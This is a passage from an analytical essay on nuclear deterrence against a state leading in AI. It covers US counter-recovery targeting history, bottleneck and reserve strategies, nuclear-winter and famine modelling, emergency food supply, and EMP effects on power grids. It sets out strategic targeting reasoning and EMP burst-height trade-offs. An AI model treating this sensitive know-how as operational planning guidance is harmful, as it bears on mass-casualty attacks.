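In the 1960s American officials measured assured destruction by the share of Soviet people and industry they could destroy. As Soviet forces grew, some of these officials doubted that this threat was the best deterrent. A Pentagon study that began in 1970 became an interagency review, NSSM 169, in 1973. Its members proposed aiming large-scale retaliation at whatever was "critical to the enemy's post-war power and recovery", according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*.

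*Secretary Brown's Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, which Zbigniew Brzezinski later sent to President Carter, includes a Pentagon account of the group's reasoning. The group thought that Soviet leaders would fear losing their power after a war more than a death toll that Americans had chosen in advance. It also doubted that the United States could inflict more deaths than it suffered. A 1972 estimate of an all-out exchange in which the Soviet Union struck first put American deaths at 123 million and Soviet deaths at 82 million, partly because more Americans lived in cities. Soviet civil defence might widen the gap, and Soviet leaders had accepted enormous losses before. The group also objected morally to a strategy that emphasised killing non-combatants.

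President Nixon adopted the idea in January 1974 in National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which also called for limited nuclear options. In April his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, issued detailed instructions in *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1974). In an all-out war, American forces were to destroy enough economic and military resources to "prolong markedly" the enemy's recovery, and to do at least moderate damage to facilities that made up about 70 percent of the "war-supporting economic base" of the Soviet Union and of China. They were not to target civilians as such, a change that the Australian strategist Desmond Ball recorded in his histories of American targeting.

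Schlesinger announced a new aim but kept much the same measure of damage. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that the previous war plan already called for destroying 70 percent of the urban-industrial sector. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) explained that the figure applied to the war-supporting base, not to all Soviet industry as many people had assumed. That base produced less than a third of the value of Soviet industrial output, so destroying 70 percent of it would remove at most about 23 percent of output. The Chiefs admitted that earlier planners had not realised this, and that such an attack "would not cripple the Soviet economy".

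The new aim also made little difference to how many people would die. Analysts found that the first war plan drawn up under NSDM-242 reduced expected Soviet deaths by about 2 percent. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) noted that planners had previously targeted the urban labour force to some extent. Officials could use the change to "reduce the moral onus" of American doctrine, but many people would still die unless the Soviet Union or China evacuated its cities.

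According to the National Security Archive, Carter's officials reviewed the policy because NSDM-242 did not seem to have given the President more choices in a crisis. In a 1979 paper published by the Office of the Historian, one White House critic warned against merely replacing "70 percent of economic recovery" with another fixed percentage. The review led to Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which Carter signed in July 1980. In *The Carter Transformation of Our Strategic Doctrine*, Brzezinski (1980) explained to Carter that recovery targets would stay in the main war plan. Everywhere else the emphasis moved to military forces, command posts and war-supporting industry, and preventing recovery became one aim among several rather than the chief purpose of an all-out attack.

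### Why planners could not choose the targets

Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, had already sent him evidence that the case for the policy was weak. The study Brown forwarded in *Nuclear Targeting Policy Review* (1978) found that general war plans gave the highest priority to hindering recovery. An attack would clearly cut Soviet output sharply, but the analysts could not tell whether it would slow recovery in the long run. They had "no confidence" that it would delay Soviet recovery more than a Soviet attack would delay America's. On China, they admitted that they did not understand the recovery process and were "quite arbitrary" in valuing each target.

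Planners lacked the tools to do better. The 1975 targeting study left "considerable judgment" over how many targets to hit, and two years later the Joint Chiefs were still asking for a way to compare how the two countries would recover. Atomic Archive reproduces an official assessment that the issues of national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis".

Economic models did not solve the problem. Michael Kennedy and Kevin Lewis discussed them in "On Keeping Them Down; or, Why Do Recovery Models Recover So Fast?", a chapter in a 1986 book that Ball edited with Jeffrey Richelson. A planner wants a model to identify the losses that would hurt most, but in most recovery models the economy can make up for almost any loss by using other inputs and moving workers and investment to wherever they are scarcest. In one 1973 simulation, the American economy recovered fully within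 15 years whether the attack used 4 percent of the Soviet arsenal or 20 percent. If that result were right, the choice of targets would hardly matter.

Suppose an industry accounts for 5 percent of the economy's input costs and an attack destroys 90 percent of it. If nothing can replace what it makes, total output falls by 90 percent. In a standard model with easy substitution, called Cobb–Douglas, output falls to

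0.1^0.05 = 0.89

of its old level, a loss of only 11 percent. So a rigid model makes almost every industry look like a perfect target, and a flexible one makes almost none worth a warhead.

Real economies are in between, and they become more flexible with time. A factory that has lost a supplier may have to stop this week but could redesign its product by next year. That would explain why Brown's analysts were sure that output would collapse at first but unsure what would happen after that.

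Both sides could now use AI and far better data to study the AI leader's economy, but any remaining uncertainty would affect them differently. Uncertainty weakened the American planners' case for the policy because they had to decide which targets deserved weapons. It would help deter an AI leader, which would have to be confident that it had found every serious bottleneck before risking a war.

### Bottlenecks, people or a reserve

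Fast regrowth works best against a rival that spreads its warheads over ordinary industrial sites. To stop an economy of 1,000 equal sites from growing, the rival must destroy as many sites each year as the country adds. At one warhead per site, that takes about 30 warheads a year if the economy grows at 3 percent and about 100 if it grows at 10 percent. If the number of sites doubles every year, it takes 1,000 warheads in the first year, more than China's whole stockpile.

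The rival would do better to target whatever the leader had failed to disperse, such as chip plants or the largest data centres. The Office of Technology Assessment, in a chapter reproduced by Atomic Archive, thought that deliberate economic strikes were much more likely than attacks on military forces to create bottlenecks that would greatly hinder recovery. Unless the leader had prepared stockpiles or spare plants before the war, regrowth would not help much, because it would stop when the leader ran out of a part it could no longer make.

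Attacking a bottleneck could be worthwhile even if the resulting shortage is temporary. Schlesinger's guidance was concerned with how strong the United States would be after the war relative to its enemy. If the AI leader's economy were two years ahead of everyone else's, a shortage that stopped its growth for two years would erase its lead over any country that kept growing. That might include the rival, because a first strike aimed only at its weapons would leave most of its industry standing. Pimpale similarly suggests that a lagging state might attack the other side's faster AI development, the source of its trouble.

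The rival could also target people instead of industry. This is the simplest answer to premise 3, because even very fast industrial growth would not bring back those killed.

Cold War planners could not easily separate killing workers from hindering recovery. Brown's study called surviving skilled labour important to recovery. According to Atomic Archive, the Office of Technology Assessment expected survivors to come disproportionately from the countryside and to lack some key industrial and technical skills. Automation would separate the two aims, since destroying a city might barely slow a robotic economy. A rival with too few warheads to attack both cities and industry would probably aim at a democracy's cities, so the leader's investment in dispersed industry would do little to weaken deterrence.

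The remaining choice is to hold some warheads back. Schlesinger wanted a strategic reserve for protection and coercion after a large exchange. Brown's study recommended being able to withhold attacks on some targets in a long war, so that the enemy still had something to lose. A rival could use a reserve the same way, or wait for the leader to rebuild something valuable and then destroy it again.

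Waiting is a poor tactic against sites that multiply quickly, but it could be devastating against large plants that take years to build. Suppose the leader has lost all its chip plants and starts m replacements at once, each taking c years. If the rival waits until they are nearly finished and destroys them all, and can repeat this until it has used W warheads that get through, the total delay is

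c × W/m

| Replacement plants under construction at once | Years to build each | Delay caused by eight arriving warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 32 years |
| 4 | 4 | 8 years |
| 8 | 1 | 1 year |

AI would help the leader most by shortening construction and making smaller plants economical, so that it could build many at once. Importing the missing parts could also defeat the tactic.

### Who gains from a long war

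A reserve is useful only if it survives until the rival wants to fire it. Brown's study found that the American reserve, with the sensors and command links it relied on, might have to last for weeks or even months, and that it could not last that long. The United States had thousands of warheads, whereas a rival that had just suffered an AI leader's first strike would have far fewer, along with damaged communications and an opponent still searching for what was left. Submarine crews also run out of food within months, and their home ports would probably be gone.

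Suppose the rival keeps 20 warheads hidden and the leader finds half of those still hidden every three months. Ten would be left after three months and about one after a year, so probably none would survive the four years it might take to build a new chip plant. If the leader needed two years to find half of them, five would be left when the plant was ready. The tactic therefore depends on whether the rival can hide weapons for about as long as the leader takes to rebuild.

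The first weeks after an attack would be a much better time for the rival to strike again. The leader might have used up many of its interceptors, its power supply might be failing, and people would need to leave their shelters for food and water. A second salvo then could do more harm per warhead than the first. Within a year or two, a leader with a fast-growing economy could have replaced its interceptors and built many more, while the rival's reserve shrank. A long war would therefore favour the leader if it got through the dangerous opening period, so a rival that understood this would have a strong reason not to save its weapons for long.

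The rival's hidden warheads might also slow the leader's recovery without being used. Because the leader could not know how many were left, it might put every new plant underground, keep cities half empty or divert factories from reconstruction to defence. The rival could offer to hold its fire in return for a ceasefire. But the leader could also threaten the rival's surviving cities and industry, and would probably have many more weapons to use against them.

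### Turning to less discriminate weapons

A state that could no longer count on hitting chosen targets might threaten indiscriminate harm instead. Goldstein and Salib, for example, suggest that a weak state could threaten to cause a nuclear winter from its own soil. Pimpale expects some threatened states to consider weapons that would harm many countries at once. He thinks the leading state would probably survive most such schemes but could still lose a few million people, which it might well consider unacceptable.

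He also gives reasons to doubt that the threat would work for long. To deter anyone, the rival would have to announce the weapon. The leader could then prepare for it, so the rival would have to keep making it more harmful. Countries outside the quarrel would have everything to lose and might impose sanctions that hampered the rest of the rival's military programme. If most of the harm would fall on the rival's own people, the leader might decide that the rival was bluffing. Quinlan questioned whether anyone would expect Britain to choose incineration over subjugation, and his doubt applies even more strongly to a government that would be incinerating itself.

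International law adds to the political objections to targeting an enemy's recovery but does not clearly forbid it. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice held that states must never make civilians the object of attack or use weapons that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also prohibits attacks on things that civilians need to survive, such as crops and drinking water, which would rule out some forms of counter-recovery targeting. The United States has never ratified it, and Britain and France maintain that its new rules do not cover nuclear weapons. The court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake, and a rival whose deterrent was failing would argue that it was in that situation.

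## Nuclear winter and the food supply

Premise 4 is that climate, famine and electromagnetic pulse do not undo what the AI leader gains from defences, shelters and dispersed industry. The damage formula counts only the harm that warheads do near where they explode, so it leaves out the climate. Smoke from burning cities could cool whole continents for years. *Public health and nuclear winter* defines nuclear winter strictly as cooling so severe that summers have winter temperatures, and more loosely to include milder cooling, less rain and damage to the ozone layer. A leader that intercepted every warhead could still lose harvests to smoke from fires that its own attack started in other countries.

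### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion starts fires over a wide area, and hot air carries their soot upwards. If the soot stays in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain washes most of it out within weeks. The stratosphere, which begins about 7 km up at the poles and 16 to 20 km up at the equator, has no rain to remove it. Sunlight heats the black particles and the air around them, so the soot rises further and spreads around the world. The soot blocks sunlight and cools the surface, which shortens growing seasons and causes harvests to fail and people to starve.

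The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, S, is roughly

S = n × A × F × e × u

where n is the number of fires, A the area each one burns, F the fuel burned per unit of area, e the share of that fuel that turns into soot, and u the share of the soot that gets high enough. Suppose 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs each burn 13 square kilometres of a dense city with 200,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. If 2 percent of the fuel becomes soot and four-fifths of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the total is about 4.2 million tonnes. If the bombs hit suburbs with a tenth of the fuel, and only a quarter of the soot rises that far, the total is 130,000 tonnes. Both sets of assumptions are defensible, and the results differ by a factor of 32.

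| Link | Main evidence | How well known |
|---|---|---|
| Fires and soot | Wartime city fires, forest fires, simulations | Poorly, especially for modern cities |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere | Wildfire smoke, simulations | Poorly, and in dispute |
| Time it stays there | Volcanic eruptions and wildfire smoke | Fairly well |
| Sunlight and temperature | Eruptions, climate models | Fairly well for a given mass of soot |
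| Harvests | Crop models built mostly to study warming | Moderately |
| Deaths | Assumptions about trade and rationing | Poorly |

Smoke from forest fires has risen this far. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned, reports that about a quarter of the smoke particles from the Australian wildfires of 2019–20 reached the stratosphere, though the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. Some of the smoke then climbed from 14 to 30 km in under three months as the sun heated it.

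Evidence from burning cities is scarcer. Smoke from the Hamburg firestorm of 1943 rose an estimated 9 to 12 km, close to the base of the stratosphere. The fire at Nagasaki covered only about a quarter of the area burned at Hiroshima, perhaps because there was less fuel and hills blocked part of the flash. Robock and Zambri (2018) found no cooling that they could distinguish from natural variation after American bombers burned Japan's cities in 1945. They estimated that those fires released only about half a million tonnes of soot, so the result does not rule out nuclear winter after a war that releases more.

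### What the climate and famine models predict

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes of soot, the estimated amount from a war in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons hit urban areas. In the simulation, the ground received 30 to 40 percent of its normal sunlight for the first six months. After a year, the average global temperature had fallen by 9.5°C, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer. The growing season shrank by nearly 90 percent in some areas, according to Rutgers University's *Nuclear Winter Would Threaten Nearly Everyone on Earth*. The mass of soot in the atmosphere fell by about 63 percent every 3.5 years, and sunlight took about a decade to return to normal.

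An older climate model gave similar results, but the researchers started both models with 150 million tonnes of soot, so their agreement is not evidence that fires would produce that much.

Much smaller wars could also harm countries outside the fighting. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills et al., 2014) studies a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized weapons, sending 5 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. It finds that the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, would thin by 20 to 50 percent over populated areas. *Self-assured destruction* (Robock and Toon, 2012) cites predictions that farm output in parts of the United States and China would fall by about 20 percent for four years after such a war.

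Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, estimated the hunger that six different amounts of soot would cause. They modelled crops and wild fish, and assumed that international food trade would stop.

| Weapons used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
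| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every case, hunger threatens far more people than the explosions kill. Northern countries suffer most because their growing seasons are already short. With 27 million tonnes of soot, food calorie production falls by 30 to 86 percent in the United States, Russia, China and other nuclear-armed states at middle and high latitudes, but by less than 10 percent in India and Pakistan.

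The death estimates are the least reliable part of nuclear winter projections. They depend on how quickly farmers change crops, how much animal feed people eat, and whether governments share food. CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), which announces a lecture by Brian Toon, an originator of the theory, describes deaths from environmental change as difficult to predict and those from blast and burns as relatively easy to compute.

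### Why Los Alamos found no nuclear winter

*Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018) re-examined the 100-weapon war between India and Pakistan. The team, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the fires instead of assuming how high their soot would rise. The fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of 5 million, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 km, where weather would soon remove it. None of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

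The same team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed at an altitude of 9 to 13 km and got cooling similar to what earlier studies predicted. The two groups therefore broadly agree about the effects of soot once it is high enough. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), they differ over the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion in a crowded city.

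The main question is whether the separate fires would merge into a firestorm, a single column of rising air that draws in wind from all sides. Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos simulation used too little fuel and too much wind, and covered too short a time. It also left out the heat released when water vapour condenses in the smoke. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos scientists said they had now tried a range of fuel loads, that their wind was light enough for a firestorm, and that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere comes early in a fire. They agreed that their simulations had not produced a firestorm, but argued one was unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities built mostly of concrete.

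They also conceded that the effect of condensation needed more research. This gap matters because condensation can lift a plume by several kilometres, according to the National Academies. But some of the simulations behind the higher estimates treat the smoke as pure black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly and rises fast. Researchers reproduced the rise of the Australian smoke with only about 2.5 percent black carbon. Smoke from cities probably contains more, but nobody has established how much.

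A third group, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, reached an intermediate result. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a global climate model. ZME Science reported that simulated fires in dense city centres cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while suburban fires had little or no effect.

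Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the dispute follows institutional interests. University scientists tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. The Livermore result fits this pattern poorly, since scientists at that weapons laboratory found substantial cooling from fires in dense cities. Fuel and fire type explain more of the difference in findings than where the scientists work.

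### The National Academies' review and later work

The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute, as it ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much cooling any particular war would cause. It found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and in how societies would respond. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, and proposed that they model wars with 2,000, 400 and 150 warheads, and a single explosion. It also thought that countries would be more likely to use about half of their arsenals than to use them all, which is what some earlier studies had assumed.

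Studies published since then have focused on the ozone layer. *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports on simulations by Zhihong Zhuo's team in which a small war in the tropics damages ozone as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that the extra ultraviolet light after the smaller war would cause thousands of deaths. These would add little to the death toll from a famine on the scale that Xia's team predicts. The health study starts from a fixed mass of soot, so it cannot show whether the soot would reach the ozone layer.

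A United Nations scientific panel is expected to report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (November 2026) described the panel as still updating the scientific assessment.

### When a successful attack harms the attacker

The astronomer Carl Sagan argued in the 1980s that even a first strike that prevented nearly all retaliation could ruin the attacker, because smoke from the victim's cities would drift around the world. Robock and Toon call this self-assured destruction. If they are right, the country leading in AI would still face a deterrent even if it could intercept every missile fired in retaliation.

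The scenario of 4,400 warheads allows a rough estimate of the attacker's share of the soot. Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, assumed that the United States would aim 1,100 weapons at Russia and 1,100 at China, which is half of the total. If American weapons also produced half of the soot, that would be 75 million tonnes, well above the amount that leaves 2.5 billion people without food in Xia's estimates. Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) set a much lower limit, concluding that any country that used more than 100 warheads against cities would do unacceptable damage to its own society, even if nobody fired back.

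An AI leader trying to disarm its rival would have little reason to burn that many cities. Many of China's new missile silos are in deserts, where there is little to burn, and Russian silos are mostly in farmland and forest. Ground-level explosions would still spread fallout, but they would produce much less soot than urban fires. The leader could reduce the soot further by using accurate non-nuclear weapons wherever they were powerful enough.

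Lowering the yield of the weapons reduces soot by a smaller proportion. In Xia's scenarios with 250 weapons, cutting the yield nearly sevenfold, from 100 to 15 kilotons, reduces the soot only from 37 to 16 million tonnes. Doubling the number of 100-kiloton weapons to 500 adds just 10 million tonnes, because the first 250 have already burned the densest places. The amount of soot therefore depends more on how many crowded city centres burn than on the total explosive power.

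Some military targets, including command posts, ports and air bases, are in or near cities. A rival could also exploit the AI leader's fear of smoke by parking its mobile missiles in suburbs. The AI leader would then have to leave some weapons alone or accept more urban fires.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much soot the retaliation might add. Each weapon produces an average of 148,000 tonnes in the scenario with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons, but only 34,000 in the one with 4,400. At those rates, forty warheads would produce between 1.4 and 5.9 million tonnes if they all reached cities, and between 0.1 and 0.6 million if defences stopped 90 percent of them. Larger warheads would raise these figures, but the Los Alamos results imply that much less of the soot would stay up. Good missile defences would protect harvests as well as cities, and a few dozen warheads are unlikely to cause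 freezing summers.

This also weakens the threat, suggested by Goldstein and Salib, that a weak state could cause a nuclear winter by detonating warheads on its own territory. By the same arithmetic, a hidden stockpile of 60 warheads would produce at most about 9 million tonnes of soot. That could cause a severe global food shortage, but the state would have to burn dozens of its own crowded districts to produce that much.

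The scientific dispute makes it hard to say how strongly the risk of nuclear winter would deter an AI leader. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed Sagan, stressed that the effects were too uncertain to know. That uncertainty should still worry a cautious leader, since even a one-in-ten chance of two billion deaths means an expected toll of 200 million. AI might narrow the uncertainty by simulating fires building by building, although researchers would have few real urban fires to check the results against. If the leader's scientists privately concluded that the danger was small, the leader would be less deterred without its rival knowing.

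### Feeding a country with little sunlight

The United States grows far more grain than its people need to survive. A person who needs 2,100 calories a day could live on about 220 kg of grain a year, so 340 million people need about 75 million tonnes. American farmers harvest around 400 million tonnes of maize alone each year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and exports. Even if four-fifths of the maize failed, the government could supply enough calories for everyone by diverting all the rest to people. This surplus would cover the 20 percent losses expected after a small nuclear war, but not years of freezing summers.

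The amount of grain in storage depends heavily on the season. In early December, American farms and warehouses hold about 300 million tonnes of maize, enough calories for four years. Just before the next harvest they hold 35 to 45 million tonnes, enough for about six months. A leader planning a confrontation could wait until the harvest was in, or build a permanent reserve. A five-year reserve would require 375 million tonnes of grain. At $200 a tonne, that would cost about $75 billion before storage, less than a tenth of the annual defence budget. The government would have to buy it over several years, because it is almost as much as a whole maize harvest.

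Farmers could also switch to hardier crops or plant further south. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examined this for New Zealand, assuming all its trade had ended. The country would have enough land to feed itself on crops such as wheat and carrots, but its existing production of frost-resistant crops would fall 71 percent short in a severe nuclear winter. It would need more seed and machinery in the right places before the cold arrived.

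Other foods need less sunlight or none. Researchers at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, have estimated how quickly the world could increase production of several of them. Alvarado and colleagues (2020) studied greenhouses, Jehn and colleagues (2024) seaweed, and García Martínez and colleagues (2021 and 2022) edible microbes that grow on hydrogen or natural gas.

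| Food | Estimated scale-up for the whole world |
|---|---|
| Crops in simple greenhouses | 36% of food needs after one year, all of them after 30 months |
| Seaweed in tropical seas | Equivalent of 45% of food demand in 9 to 14 months |
| Microbes fed on natural gas | 7–11% of protein needs within a year |
| Microbes fed on hydrogen | 3–10% of protein needs after one year |

The greenhouses would add about $2.30 to the price of a kilogram of dry food, and protein from natural gas would sell for $3 to $5 a kilogram. Much of the seaweed would have to be used for animal feed and fuel, because it contains too much iodine for people to live on. ALLFED researchers have also proposed converting paper mills to make sugar, using enzymes to break down the cellulose in wood fibre. The mills already have much of the equipment. Sugar supplies energy but no protein, so people would also need other foods.

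These estimates assume that factories, power grids and trade keep working. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which plans balanced diets for the 150-million-tonne case, lists damage to industry, energy and trade among its main uncertainties. A country that had just lost its ports and refineries could not expand food production as quickly as the table shows.

Automated industry could change that by building the plants in advance, or quickly afterwards from surviving sites. Energy might then be the limit. The food that 340 million people eat supplies energy at a rate of about 35 gigawatts. If hydrogen-fed microbes converted electricity into food energy at 20 percent efficiency, feeding everyone this way would take about 175 gigawatts, roughly a third of present American generation. Growing crops under electric lamps is only 1 to 2 percent efficient, so it would take 1,700 to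 3,500 gigawatts, several times what the country now generates. An economy that had grown many times larger before the war might be able to supply even that.

Solar panels are easy to disperse, but in the severe scenario they would lose more than half their output just when the food factories needed power. Nuclear reactors and gas plants don't depend on sunlight, but the rival could target them. An AI leader that relied on solar power would need a larger grain reserve or a second source of energy.

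### Famine outside the AI leader's borders

A global famine would affect the leader even if it could feed its own people. Japan grows less than 40 percent of the calories it consumes, and other American allies in Asia also depend heavily on imported food. Some of these allies make the chips and machine tools that the leader might need for reconstruction, and their factories would not run for long if their workers were starving. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could raise food prices and cause failures in water, power and finance far from any explosion.

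The leader could prevent some of this starvation. Feeding the 255 million people left without food in Xia's smallest scenario would take about 56 million tonnes of grain a year, less than the United States would set aside for itself. The largest scenario leaves 5.3 billion people without food, and they would need nearly 1.2 billion tonnes a year, about three times the American maize harvest. Factories able to make that much food would have to exist before the war, because most of the victims would die within two years.

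Other governments would know this in advance. Uninvolved countries might support the rival or cut off trade to stop the leader from risking a war that could starve them. After a war, some of the hungry countries would have nuclear weapons and could use them to demand food from the only state with a surplus. Even a leader indifferent to foreign lives would have to deal with those threats while its interceptors were depleted and its recovery had barely begun.

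## Electromagnetic pulse, radiation and automated infrastructure

Nuclear winter would require many burning cities, but the electromagnetic pulse (EMP) from a single warhead exploding above the atmosphere could damage electronics across most of the United States. The warhead would not have to survive re-entry or hit anything, so short-range defences around cities could not stop it. An economy run by data centres, robots and satellites would also have far more electronics to lose than today's. Premise 4 therefore requires the AI leader to keep its machines running after an EMP, or to restart them quickly.

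### Three pulses from one explosion

The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules roughly 20 to 40 km above the ground. The Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, and the electrons' sudden movement produces an intense radio pulse called E1. Cables act as aerials, and the pulse causes a surge that they carry into connected equipment.

A weaker pulse, E2, follows and resembles nearby lightning. Ordinary lightning protection can probably handle it, unless E1 has already damaged that protection. The explosion also distorts the Earth's magnetic field for up to several minutes, which produces the slow pulse, E3. The figures below come from *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, a 2020 paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which American utilities help to fund.

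| Pulse | Peak field | Duration | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Under a microsecond | Electronics and the cables leading to them |
| E2 | About 100 volts per metre | Up to 10 milliseconds | Equipment without lightning protection |
| E3 | Tens of volts per kilometre | Seconds to minutes | Long power lines and their transformers |

E3 induces little voltage per metre, but the voltage adds up along a power line. A field of 35 volts per kilometre puts 10,500 volts across a 300 km line. If the circuit's total resistance is 10 ohms, about 1,000 amperes of nearly direct current flow through transformers built for alternating current. This saturates the transformers' iron cores, overheats some of their parts, and can collapse the grid's voltage.

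E1 reaches everything within sight of the explosion. The area of ground it covers is

A = 2πR²h / (R + h)

where R is the Earth's radius and h is the height of the burst. At 200 km this comes to 7.8 million square kilometres, nearly the area of the contiguous United States. The field is much weaker over most of that area than at its peak. A burst at 75 km produces a stronger peak but covers only 3 million square kilometres, so an attacker has to choose between strength and reach.

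### What the 1962 tests did

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton device, Starfish Prime, 400 km above the Pacific. The explosion knocked out 36 strings of street lights and set off burglar alarms in Hawaii, about 1,450 km away, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*.

The explosion also released fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field trapped around the planet. The congressional EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008) counts 21 satellites that were in orbit then or were launched in the following weeks. Radiation damaged eight of them badly enough to impair or end their missions. No public record shows what happened to the other 13.

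The Soviet tests over Kazakhstan in 1961 and 1962 provide more evidence about effects on power and telephone lines than tests over the ocean, because they took place above land. Mario Rabinowitz's sceptical 1987 paper, *Effect of the Fast Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse on the Electric Power Grid*, argued that nobody had reported outages from such tests. Russian accounts that became public in the mid-1990s contradicted this, describing a 300-kiloton explosion in October 1962 that disabled a 570 km telephone line and shut down a long underground power cable.

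Solar storms provide further evidence about E3, because they also send slow currents through power lines. *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience* (2023) reports that a storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec after seven pieces of equipment failed within 57 seconds. Six million people lost power, most of them for less than nine hours. The same storm ruined a large transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey.

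### The dispute over the American grid

American officials during the Cold War worried mainly that the Soviet Union would use EMP to cut off their command system and prevent retaliation, according to the *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018). The EMP Commission shifted attention to civilian life. It thought the grid in the affected region was almost certain to collapse, and that restoring even reduced service could take many weeks, or more than a year in some places.

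The Commission exposed four industrial control systems to simulated pulses and injected surges into other equipment. Old electromechanical relays were immune. Desktop computers and the terminals that control remote equipment failed most easily, and at times every control system malfunctioned in some way. But the Commission usually tested only one or two samples of each type. It had no model that could predict the combined effect of thousands of failures, so its blackout forecast rests on expert judgement.

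EPRI reached a milder conclusion in 2019, after a three-year study with 63 utilities. Its engineers calculated the surges that a one-megaton burst at 200 km would send into substations, then compared them with those that broke equipment in the laboratory (Horton, 2019, *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*). They concentrated on digital protective relays, small computers that disconnect lines and transformers when something goes wrong.

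| | EMP Commission | EPRI (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Surge at which relays malfunction | 3,000–5,000 volts | 15,000–80,000 volts |
| Peak E3 field (volts per kilometre) | 85 | 35 |
| Parts of the grid considered | Power plants, transmission and local distribution | Transmission only |
| Likely blackout | A large region, for weeks to over a year | Several states |

EPRI estimated that a peak E1 field of 25,000 volts per metre would damage or disrupt relays at about 5 percent of transmission line terminals, and that 50,000 volts per metre would affect about 15 percent. Doubling the field thus roughly tripled the estimate, whereas the Commission's rule of thumb was that it would increase damage about tenfold. EPRI expected recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities had first protected their substations against E1.

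In OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government and industry specialists, objected that the EPRI study assumed a single weapon and a burst too high to produce the strongest fields. They also doubted that thousands of simultaneous relay failures would do less harm than the 2003 blackout, which started with overgrown trees and cut power to 50 million people.

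Later work supports EPRI on the large transformers. In January 2021, the US Department of Energy published benchmark fields with an E3 peak of 25 volts per kilometre for present threats and 50 for possible future ones. EPRI's *Updated Late-Time High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (E3 HEMP) Transformer Thermal Assessment* (2022) applied these fields to 11 possible targets and found at most eight transformers at risk of overheating. With the older field of 35 volts per kilometre, supplied by the Los Alamos laboratory, it found up to 49 at risk because that field covers a much larger area. EPRI had reported 21 in 2019, and a single transformer design accounted for most of the increase.

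However, these calculations include only overheating. The Commission worried that relays damaged by E1 would fail to protect transformers from surges as the grid collapsed, and there is still little evidence on whether they would. A team from the Sandia and Los Alamos laboratories and two other institutions is building a model of both pulses, and *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis* (2024) describes the American grid's vulnerability as "not well known".

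Protection has advanced slowly. President Trump ordered federal agencies to improve resilience to EMP in March 2019, but utilities had no legal duty to harden civilian equipment. By November 2020, the Electric Power Research Institute was working on trial protection at 19 substations and had finished the work at one.

A single burst would probably black out several states, and permanent damage to hundreds of large transformers looks unlikely. But a rival with 40 warheads could use three or four for such bursts, and nobody can say with confidence how long the controls would take to repair.

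### What would stop an automated economy

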